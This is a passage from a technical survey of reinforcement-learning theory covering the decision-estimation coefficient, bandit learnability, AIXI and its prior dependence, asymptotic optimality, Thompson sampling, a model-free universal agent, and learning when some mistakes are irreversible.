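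The decision-estimation coefficient of H, relative to a reference model M̄, is

dec_λ(H, M̄) = min over p of max over M in H of E[ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − λ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ],

where the learner draws π from the probability distribution p. The reference M̄ is the learner's current estimate of the truth. The function f^M(π) is the expected reward of decision π in model M, and π_M is the best decision in M, so the first two terms give the regret of π if M is true. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the same measure of error as in Hutter's bound for Bayesian mixtures. Here it measures how different the outcome of π would look under M and under the estimate. The positive number λ is an exchange rate between regret and information. If the coefficient is small, the learner can choose its decisions so that a large regret always comes with evidence that its estimate is wrong.

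The matching algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, repeats three steps. It estimates the model from all the data so far, finds the distribution p that attains the minimum for that estimate, and draws a decision from p. Since M* is one of the models in the maximum, the expected regret in a round is at most the coefficient plus λ times the expected squared distance between M* and the estimate. Over T rounds,

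regret ≤ T × dec_λ + λ × Est(T),

where dec_λ is the largest coefficient for any estimate the learner might form, and Est(T) is the total estimation error. If H is finite and the estimate is a Bayesian mixture with equal weights, Hutter's bound gives Est(T) ≤ ln|H|. The second term therefore comes entirely from the theory of prediction, and the coefficient measures the extra cost of having to act.

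For a bandit with A arms, suppose that all rewards are 0 or 1 and that the current estimate gives every arm a mean of 1/2. Whatever p is, some arm has probability at most 1/A. Now consider a model in which that arm's mean is higher by Δ. The learner loses about Δ in most rounds, and it sees a difference, of size Δ², only when it tries that arm. The expression in brackets is then roughly Δ − λΔ²/A, which is largest at Δ = A/(2λ), where it equals A/(4λ). Foster and colleagues show that the coefficient is indeed proportional to A/λ. The regret is therefore at most cAT/λ + λ ln|H| for some constant c, and choosing λ = √(cAT/ln|H|) gives

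2√(cAT ln|H|),

which grows with the square root of T.

The 2021 paper also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, but it could be far below the upper bound. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) narrowed the gap by replacing the information penalty with a limit, so that the maximum covers only models whose expected squared distance from M̄ is at most ε². Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret lies between T times the coefficient at ε² = 1/T and T times the coefficient at ε² = Est(T)/T. The lower bound makes sense because T rounds aren't enough to reliably distinguish two models whose outcomes differ by less than about 1/T per round in squared distance. In the bandit example, the limit Δ²/A ≤ 1/T allows Δ = √(A/T), and losing that much in each of T rounds gives a regret of √(AT).

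The only gap they leave is the factor Est(T), which can be large. For example, if each of the A arms can have any of 100 mean values, ln|H| is about 4.6A, so this general upper bound grows like A√T. But the simple optimistic algorithm achieves √(AT) up to a logarithmic factor.

### Comparison with VC dimension

Foster, Golowich and Han write that the coefficient plays a similar role to VC dimension. This seems fair in two respects. For any class of models, the coefficient gives a lower bound that no algorithm can beat, and it comes with a general recipe for an algorithm, much as empirical risk minimisation is the recipe for classification.

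It also explains the lock, though only in the 2023 version. Hanneke and Yang pointed out that the 2021 lower bound on regret is below 1 for a lock with infinitely many sequences. No agent can learn to open such a lock, so the true regret grows in proportion to T. The 2021 bound used only reference models from H, and in each of these a particular sequence wins. A learner with such an estimate can try that sequence and find out at once whether the estimate is right. The 2023 version also allows mixtures of these models. For the lock with 20 choices, the even mixture gives every sequence about a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Whatever the learner's strategy, there is some sequence it chooses with probability at most 2^(−20). The model in which that sequence wins gives a regret of nearly 1 but differs from the mixture by only about 3 × 2^(−20). Up to constants and logarithms, the lower bound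 then rules out success in fewer than a few hundred thousand tries.

Hanneke and Yang show that no simple, explicit quantity can decide learnability for every class of bandit problems in the way the VC dimension does for classifiers. They describe a bandit problem, with one arm for each real number, whose learnability is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Adding one further axiom to ZFC makes the problem learnable, and adding a different one makes it unlearnable. Their proof starts from a problem that Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2019 to be undecidable in the same sense. In that problem, a learner sees independent samples from an unknown distribution P and has to choose, from a given family of sets, one with nearly the highest probability. In the bandit version, each set h has an arm that gives a reward of (2 + P(h))/3. The remaining arms give at most 1/3, but the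 exact reward of a randomly chosen one encodes a sample from P. Finding a nearly optimal arm is then equivalent to solving the original problem.

This construction depends on rewards without noise, whose digits can carry unlimited information. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) shows that the difficulty disappears if a class allows arbitrary noise around each mean reward. Such a class is learnable if and only if, for every α > 0, there are a fixed distribution over arms and a v > 0 such that an arm drawn from the distribution is within α of the best with probability at least v, whichever reward function is true.

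The condition is sufficient because a learner can draw about (1/v) ln(2/δ) arms from that distribution and test each many times. To show that it is also necessary, suppose an algorithm succeeds within T tries with probability 1 − δ, and replace the reward for each try with a fair coin flip. If the true rewards are 0 or 1, the flips match them with probability 2^(−T), so the algorithm ends on a nearly optimal arm with probability at least (1 − δ)2^(−T). The coin flips don't depend on the true reward function, so the algorithm's final arm follows a fixed distribution of the required kind.

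The quantity v determines whether a class is learnable, but it only loosely constrains how many tries are needed. Hanneke and Wang prove that the number can be anywhere between about log(1/v) and 1/v. For v = 2^(−20), that range runs from about 20 to a million. The low end occurs when the class includes arms whose mean reward, 1/3 or 2/3, shows the agent whether the winning arm is to the left or right. By contrast, VC dimension determines both whether a class is learnable and, up to a constant factor, how many labelled examples are needed.

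The comparison with VC dimension is therefore only partly justified. The undecidable problem is too artificial to matter in practice, but the unexplained estimation factor also affects ordinary finite classes. The main questions in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) are still which classes of reward functions are learnable and how.

### Good features are not enough

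The usual way to handle a huge number of states is to describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that values are a weighted sum of these features. A natural value to model this way is Q*, the expected total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. If Q* is exactly linear in the given features, the agent only has to learn d weights.

Reinforcement learning can still take exponentially many episodes when Q*, the optimal value function, is linear in d known features. The lower bounds that Foster and colleagues collected in 2021 include one of order 2^d for this setting, and Weisz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had already found such hardness results. If the environment is deterministic, the bound falls to d. If the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the features, the best achievable regret is of order d√T. Features that describe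 the transitions and rewards are thus far more useful than features that only describe the values of the best policy.

Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2019, with a construction much like the lock, that slightly inaccurate features can be useless even in a deterministic environment. A space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular vectors. With 900 features, each of the lock's 2^20 sequences can have its own vector of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most 0.25 in absolute value. If the weights equal the winning sequence's vector, the weighted sum of the features is exactly 1 for that sequence and within 0.25 of the true reward, 0, for all the others. The features are therefore fairly accurate, but every failed try still earns a reward of exactly 0, so they don't make the lock any easier to open. Each further choice doubles the number of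 sequences but requires only about 44 more features.

By contrast, Hanneke and Yang note that when rewards are exactly linear and noiseless, a learner can find all the weights by trying d suitably chosen arms. The lock is impossible here, because a linear function can't be 0 almost everywhere and 1 at a single point if the arms cover all directions. The problem returns when rewards below a threshold are set to 0, which Foster and colleagues call a ReLU bandit. The lower bound is then again of order 2^d.

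### When exploration takes more computation than prediction

All these bounds are on the amount of data needed, not on computing time. The algorithms behind them may have to search the whole class H, which is infeasible if H is, for example, the set of all settings of a neural network. Supervised learning looks just as infeasible in theory but often works in practice. A useful question is therefore whether acting becomes computationally easy if we assume that prediction is.

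*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies this question for block MDPs, in which the agent sees complicated observations, such as images, generated by a small number of hidden states. An unknown decoding function from a class Φ maps each observation to its hidden state. The number of episodes an agent needs grows only polynomially with ln|Φ| and the size of the hidden MDP. The matching prediction problem is regression, where the learner receives independent pairs of an observation and a label and has to predict the expected label for new observations. The expected label depends only on the hidden state.

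Their main theorem concerns reward-free exploration, where the agent must find a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible. For any constant C, they construct a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (HAS ln|Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where H is now the length of an episode and S is the number of hidden states.

The theorem relies on a cryptographic assumption about learning parities with noise, a problem in which the learner must recover a secret string of n bits from random samples. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string u and one further bit. That bit records whether the secret and u both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, but it is flipped with probability 1/2 − δ. Without the flips, anyone could recover the secret by solving linear equations. Golowich and colleagues assume that when δ is very small, the time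 needed to recover it grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

A simplified version of their construction has two hidden states, 0 and 1, and two-step episodes. The initial state b is random, and the agent's action either keeps or switches the state. Each observation contains a noisy parity sample with b added to its last bit (where 1 + 1 = 0) and an encrypted copy of the state. To end in state 0 every time, the agent has to work out b from the first observation.

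In regression, the labels carry information about b, so adding an accurate label to the observation's last bit cancels b and leaves an ordinary parity sample, flipped with probability 1/2 − δ. An exploring agent has no labels. It can instead add the two observations from the same episode and correct for its own action, which also cancels b but combines the noise from both observations, raising the flip probability to 1/2 − 2δ². For δ = 0.01, the bit is wrong 49% of the time in regression and 49.98% of the time in exploration. Under the assumption, exploration can be harder than regression by more than any fixed power.

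In this small example, an agent that acts at random reaches each of the two states half the time, so the full proof uses longer episodes in which random actions explore badly. A technical restriction of the theorem is that regression is easy only on the kinds of data an agent could collect in that family of MDPs. Golowich and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because an agent would hardly need any other kind.

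A second theorem covers agents that do receive rewards and can also call an oracle, a subroutine that solves regression problems and whose running time isn't counted. Suppose pseudorandom permutations with sub-exponential security exist, another standard type of assumption in cryptography. Then for some families of block MDPs, the agent needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error. In these families, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent learns nothing by comparing the results of two sequences. It therefore can't efficiently produce useful labels for the oracle to predict.

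Regression is enough in several easier cases. If a dataset covers everything that any policy would reach, the agent doesn't need to explore. When episodes last one step, choosing actions at random explores well enough. In deterministic environments, the agent can build a short list of action sequences that together reach all the states, using regression to tell their results apart.

For the general case, researchers have designed algorithms that use stronger oracles. Some of these oracles search over possible labels as well as predictors, so the agent doesn't have to supply the labels. Another oracle predicts from two observations at different steps of an episode, so the agent can use one part of its experience to label another. In 2024, Golowich and colleagues thought that this last oracle, which stays close to ordinary regression, might be the right one for block MDPs.

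## Can one agent learn to act well in every computable environment?

The regret bounds for learning to act assume a restricted class of models, such as MDPs with a known number of states. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this restriction for prediction by covering every computable source. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, used the same mixture to define an agent, AIXI, and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the known optimality results for AIXI are either trivial or depend on an arbitrary choice of prior.

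### AIXI's equation

We build a universal prior over sequences by feeding random bits to a universal machine U as its program. For an agent, the machine also reads the agent's actions, and the program p acts as the environment. It reads action a₁ and prints e₁, which consists of an observation and a reward r₁. It then reads a₂, prints e₂, and so on, without access to later actions.

For an agent that lives for m steps and maximises total reward, AIXI's action at step t is

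aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ over eₜ of … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ over p of 2^(−|p|).

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over the programs that print the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. The steps before t have already happened, so programs that contradict them are excluded, which is how AIXI learns. Each remaining program p has weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Multiplying by the future rewards and summing over possible percepts gives the expected reward, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the choice of action. The maxima alternate with the sums because the agent will choose each later action after seeing what came before it.

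For example, suppose the email assistant has to send two payment reminders, and each can be formal or friendly. Suppose also that there are only two programs. The 1-bit program has weight 1/2 and gives a reward of 0.4 for a formal reminder and 0 for a friendly one. The 2-bit program has weight 1/4 and gives 0.4 for a formal reminder and 1 for a friendly one.

If the first reminder is friendly, the assistant can tell from the reward which program it faces. After a reward of 1, it sends another friendly reminder and earns 2 in total. After a reward of 0, it switches to a formal reminder and earns 0.4 in total. The weighted sum is (1/4 × 2) + (1/2 × 0.4) = 0.7. If the first reminder is formal, the assistant learns nothing about the program. A second formal reminder then gives 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6, and a friendly one gives (1/2 × 0.4) + (1/4 × 1.4) = 0.55. AIXI therefore starts with a friendly reminder,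 even though a formal one has the higher expected immediate reward, 0.4 against 0.33. If it had to fix both actions in advance, it would send two formal reminders. The alternating maxima in the equation already account for the value of information, so the equation has no separate term for exploration.

AIXI is incomputable, like the mixture it uses. Hutter also defined a version with limits on time and program length, AIXItl.

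### Programs that stop

Like Levin's mixture, AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure: its probabilities sum to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Leike and Hutter define value step by step, so the agent receives no reward after such a program stops. One can interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a utility to a whole history instead of adding up rewards. This requires a utility for histories that a program predicts only in part. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what follows is as natural as treating it as death. The agent's beliefs are then imprecise probabilities, and its expected utility is a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works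 when some of the probability isn't assigned to any particular outcome. The standard value function is a special case. If rewards can't be negative, assuming the worst about an unknown future has the same effect as assuming death, since both add nothing. But they find that the most general utilities under the death interpretation don't correspond to any Choquet integral of this kind.

### What carries over from prediction

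The dominance argument still works for the actions the agent takes, so AIXI's predictions about the consequences of its own behaviour improve just as Solomonoff's do. Leike and Hutter cite the resulting theorem that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1.

No such theorem covers the actions AIXI doesn't take. Suppose the assistant sends reminders forever with a discount factor of 0.99, and the program that rewards friendly reminders is 8 bits longer than the other one. The longer program then has about 0.4% of the weight. A friendly reminder is worth trying only if that share is above 0.66%, so the assistant sends a formal one. It receives a reward of 0.4, as both programs predicted, so the weights stay the same and it makes the same choice at the next step. The assistant correctly predicts every reward it receives but never sends a friendly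 reminder, even if friendly reminders would always have earned 1.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over the computable environments.

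### The dogmatic prior

A badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For example, we can add a third program to the original reminder example. It also gives a reward of 0.4 for formal reminders, but from the first friendly reminder onward it gives 0 at every step. If this program has more than a third of the total weight, the assistant never sends a friendly reminder. All three programs give the same reward for formal reminders, so the assistant never gets any evidence against the third program.

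Leike and Hutter turn this into a general construction, the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π and any small ε above 0, they define an environment ν that behaves like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent deviates even once, every reward from then on is 0. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it counts as universal. ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so ν's share of the weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). Only the remaining share can give any reward after a deviation, so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the weight and the expected value of deviating is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as π's expected value under ξ stays above ε. If the agent's life is finite, a suitable prior exists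 for every policy, computable or not. Leike later adapted the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture itself.

For example, if π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than coin flips. It avoids this if its horizon is a single step, because an obvious mistake then has value less than ε.

The same change of prior hardly affects prediction. With ε = 0.01, ξ′ gives every sequence at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so a predictor that uses ξ′ loses at most 8 bits more than one that uses ξ over the entire future. But an agent that uses ξ′ can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned, because its prior determines which data it sees.

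A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal for an agent that acts for m steps. The prior's universal machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before running the rest of the program. All actions are then equally likely to produce a given result.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but no accepted definition of a natural machine excludes them. One could require that the machine and a reference machine be able to simulate each other with short programs. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, simulation in one direction takes only 7 extra bits, and the program length in the other direction depends largely on how complicated π is. A simple dogma could therefore pass the test, and someone would still have to choose the reference machine. The example of the assistant that never sends friendly reminders shows that a prior can stop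 exploration for good without any threat of punishment.

### Bayes-optimal, Pareto optimal and self-optimising policies

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, so no policy has a higher expected value under AIXI's prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this expected value as a measure of intelligence in 2007. The measure depends heavily on the choice of universal machine, as the dogmatic prior shows. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under some universal prior. An AIXI built with one universal prior can also score close to the minimum under another.

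Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, has this property. If a rival behaves differently from a policy π, there is a first history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, and the same argument works against every rival, so π is Pareto optimal. Even an assistant that deletes all its user's mail is Pareto optimal in this sense. Restricting the class to POMDPs with finitely many hidden states doesn't help, because the environment in the proof is one of them.

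Hutter's self-optimising theorem of 2002 is more informative. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if the gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every member of the class, whatever the history. The theorem states that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too. The ergodic MDPs, in which the agent keeps returning to its starting state whatever it does, are one class with such a policy, provided the agent's horizon grows without limit. The class of all computable environments has no such policy. AIXI can get stuck in a loop even in an ergodic MDP, because it also considers environments that punish deviation.

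### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter ask what an agent could achieve without relying on a good prior. They define a policy's value as its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current situation, whereas regret compares it with the best policy from the start. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent in a trap therefore still counts as optimal.

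No deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. Suppose the agent can go up for a reward of 1/2 or down for 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making runs of 29 steps down, because each run lowers its value noticeably. A second environment can match the first up to that point, but afterwards a run of 29 steps down unlocks a reward of 1 for going down. The agent never discovers this, so its value is at most 1/2, while always going down is worth about 3/4.

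An agent can avoid this problem by randomising. Suppose it goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/29). This probability goes to zero, so the agent loses less and less reward by exploring. But the chance of 29 steps down in a row is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so the agent still completes such runs infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. The paper also tentatively conjectures that no agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon.

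Inq is incomputable, and no computable deterministic policy can achieve even weak optimality. For any such policy, some computable environment gives reward 0 for the action the policy chooses and reward 1 for every other action. This is Putnam's argument applied to actions instead of predictions.

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The policy goes through a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step k it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of about ln k random actions. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, but they continue forever and keep getting longer. If the current model led to a persistently worse policy, each sufficiently long burst would have some fixed chance of following the true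 best policy and exposing the error. The guarantee doesn't cover any realistic timescale. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bursts don't reach the effective horizon of 459 steps until around step 10^199.

If the discount weights are 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and no policy is weakly optimal. Finding some rewards might require an experiment as long as the time the agent has already run. The agent may miss such a reward if it stops running these experiments, but if it continues, they take up a fixed fraction of its time.

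### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar guarantee for stochastic environments using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, which is its weights over environments updated on the data so far. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. If the true environment belongs to a countable class and has positive prior weight, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean.

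Let μ be the true environment, ρ the one the agent draws, and π_μ and π_ρ their best policies. The proof shows that, with probability approaching 1,

value of π_μ in μ ≈ value of π_μ in ρ ≤ value of π_ρ in ρ ≈ value of π_ρ in μ.

The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy for ρ. The approximations hold because an agent's predictions about its own behaviour converge. A Thompson sampler has some lasting chance of following each of π_μ and π_ρ, so both count as its own behaviour. An environment in which either policy led to different results than in μ would lose its weight.

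This is how Thompson sampling escapes the dogmatic prior. Suppose the punishing program in the reminder example has half the weight and the program that rewards friendly reminders has a sixth. AIXI would never send a friendly reminder, but a Thompson sampler draws the rewarding program one time in six and then acts as if that program were true. It would do this even if the punishing program were true. The prior can still delay learning. If the class contains the mixture ξ itself and the prior gives ξ nearly all the weight, the agent behaves like AIXI most of the time.

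Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which a shortcut to a better reward might open after any step. If the shortcut never opens, the agent still keeps sampling environments in which it has opened, and each time it follows the suboptimal plan to the end.

Exploring this way can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose arm 1 of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 every time and has a regret of 1. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other arms before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500.

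### When regret is sublinear

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit regret, because regret also includes the lasting effects of early mistakes. Leike and colleagues therefore add a recoverability assumption. They compare an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that follows any other policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one. The difference between the two agents' expected values from step t onward must go to zero as t grows, even for the worst initial policy.

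The theorem also requires that the discount weights be positive and decreasing, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than t. Under these conditions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average regret per step goes to zero. Thompson sampling is one such policy, but the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

Recoverability is a strong assumption under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment must allow ever faster recovery. If winning back an offended client always takes 200 steps, an agent with a fixed horizon loses as much from an insult in its tenth year as in its first. A slowly growing horizon avoids this. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly as √t, and a finite POMDP is recoverable whenever the agent can always get back to the states that matter. If the environment isn't recoverable,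 regret can grow linearly even for an agent that knows μ and maximises discounted reward, because it may accept a permanent loss later for a gain now.

### An agent without a model of its environment

All these agents predict what the environment will do and then work out the best response. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that it learns action values or a policy directly. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). They describe it as the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically near-optimal in general environments.

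For each available action, AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps if it takes that action and then continues with its usual behaviour. It makes these predictions with a Bayesian mixture over return predictors instead of environments, and it never simulates the environment or plans ahead. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

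The agent learns an action's return only H steps later, so Kim and Lee use N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, and by its next turn the returns from all its earlier turns are available.

AIQI is provably strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best possible value eventually stays below any given number greater than ε. For a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the conditions of the proof allow a random action rate of 1 in 10,000, returns computed over 917 steps and rounded to one of 10,000 levels, and 1,307 predictors. The impossibility theorem for deterministic policies doesn't apply, because AIQI never stops taking occasional random actions.

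AIQI learns to act nearly optimally even though it never plans. Once its predictions are accurate, it almost always takes the action that is best given its own later behaviour, so changing a single action would gain little. Kim and Lee show that AIQI falls short of the best policy by at most the discounted sum of these small gains along the path the best policy would take. Its predictions therefore need to be accurate on that path as well, and its random actions give it a small chance of following any path of a given length. That chance can be extremely small. With the same settings and two actions, the proof requires the error in the predicted probabilities to fall to about 10^(−1,680), so it gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

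The main assumption is that the mixture contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This grain of truth condition is self-referential because the policy depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. They also apply their method to Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions. Its original optimality proof relied on assumptions they consider unjustified, and they show that adding random exploration makes these unnecessary.

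AIQI depends on its own experience more than AIXI does. Suppose it learns from the records of a secretary who never follows up on her first message to a new client. First messages will look worthless, because AIQI learns their value when nobody follows up. Kim and Lee prove that in some such cases a self-optimising policy exists but AIQI's policy isn't even close to optimal. AIQI avoids this problem when it learns from its own actions, but it has to keep taking random actions for as long as it runs.

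## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes are irreversible?

Most regret bounds for agents assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. An example with a single choice shows why they need some assumption of this kind.

### Two buttons

An agent has to press button A or button B at its first step. In environment X, pressing A brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and pressing B brings 0, whatever the agent does later. In environment Y, the buttons have the opposite effects. Plaut calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Permanent zero reward is a trap, a situation from which the agent can never regain what it has lost.

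Suppose a policy presses A with probability p. The best policy for each environment earns m over m steps, so the regret is (1 − p)m in X and pm in Y. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the agent has to choose before it sees any evidence and can't use the evidence afterwards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses nearly the same pair of environments to show that even a finite class can be unlearnable. Each environment is easy to learn on its own, since some policy presses the right button.

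With a prior, the agent can choose the action with the lowest expected regret. If it gives X a probability of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy presses A. Its regret is zero in X and m in Y, so its expected regret is 0.1m, or 100 over 1,000 steps. Flipping a coin has an expected regret of 500. Thompson sampling presses A with probability 0.9, and its expected regret is 180 because it explores even though exploration has no benefit here.

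Regret also depends on whether we treat uncertainty as chance within one environment or as uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. Suppose there is a single environment where a fair coin decides after the press whether the rewards will be 1 or 0. No policy has an expected total reward above m/2, so every policy has zero regret. Yet the agent's prospects are the same as if X and Y were separate environments with equal prior probability.

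### Environments that forgive

The usual way to avoid this problem is to consider only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. UCRL2's regret bound does this by assuming a finite diameter. Another approach divides the agent's experience into episodes and resets the environment after each one. Some authors don't use resets, and instead compare the agent in each episode with a policy that starts the episode in the same state as the agent. Kosoy points out that under this definition of regret, an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret, because in later episodes the comparison policy starts in the trap too.

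Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, found weaker conditions, under which an agent must be able to get back to high rewards but not necessarily to every state. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy still achieves the best possible upper limit of average reward (the highest level to which the average keeps returning). For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is a single policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best level infinitely often, though it may drop in between.

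To keep the average from dropping, the agent must also be able to recover quickly. In a value-stable environment, an agent that has made k bad moves can catch up with one that made none, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. An email assistant's environment meets this condition if a client always takes 200 days to forgive rudeness, but not if the client stays away for as long as the assistant was rude, even though the environment is still recoverable. Ryabko and Hutter prove that any countable class of value-stable environments has a policy that achieves the best average reward in every member. The policy acts on one hypothesis and occasionally tests another under which the average reward would be higher. Fast recovery keeps the reward lost to these tests to a vanishing share of the total.

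Neither condition holds for the two buttons. For environments where some mistakes are irreversible, Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case optimal value, which is the best average still achievable after the worst possible history. In X and Y this value is 0, so every policy reaches it.

The restriction to forgiving environments excludes many tasks for which people would want a guarantee. Kosoy's examples are spacecraft control, surgery and rescue work, when no simulation is accurate enough for training. An office assistant's job is also excluded if the assistant can email the salary list to a customer.

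### Exploring until destroyed

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than low regret, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that even this goal is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event E, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

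E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause E with at least some probability ε > 0. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. For example, if an assistant has the administrator rights to delete its own account, the theorem implies that it will eventually do so unless it loses the ability. The paper counts this loss as incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities.

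The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it carried out the plan only ten times, although the opportunity kept returning. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have no evidence against this environment, where it would keep passing up a much better policy. That contradicts strong optimality, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. Each attempt causes E with probability at least ε. With ε = 0.001, the chance that E has happened passes 99% after about 4,600 attempts.

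The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value doesn't approach the maximum. An agent already getting nearly maximal rewards would have no reason to look for better ones. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything even without this assumption. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the opportunity to arise in a positive fraction of all time steps.

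The theorem doesn't say how soon the agent will be destroyed, and it doesn't cover agents that rule out some computable environments in advance. I.i.d. classification and the regret bounds for MDPs both depend on ruling out some possibilities, so it is reasonable to ask the same of an agent. But it is hard to choose which possibilities to rule out without testing them first.

### Accepting Bayes-optimality

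One response is to give up on guarantees for each environment and maximise expected reward under a prior. Such an agent can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 but may switch to giving 1 at some unknown step. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to this switch never happening, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the switch will never happen rises to 102/103. One more try would then lower the expected value to about 0.455 at most, so the agent never tries again.

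The paper calls it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when further exploration isn't worth the risk. This approach needs no helper and no restriction on the environment, but it gives no guarantee about regret in the true environment. The prior alone determines whether the agent avoids a real trap, falls into it, or spends its life avoiding one that doesn't exist, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior.

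### Pessimism about plausible environments

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that has a mentor and plans for the worst case, which gives it a reason to avoid anything new. The agent collects its models of the environment, starting with the one with the highest posterior probability, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

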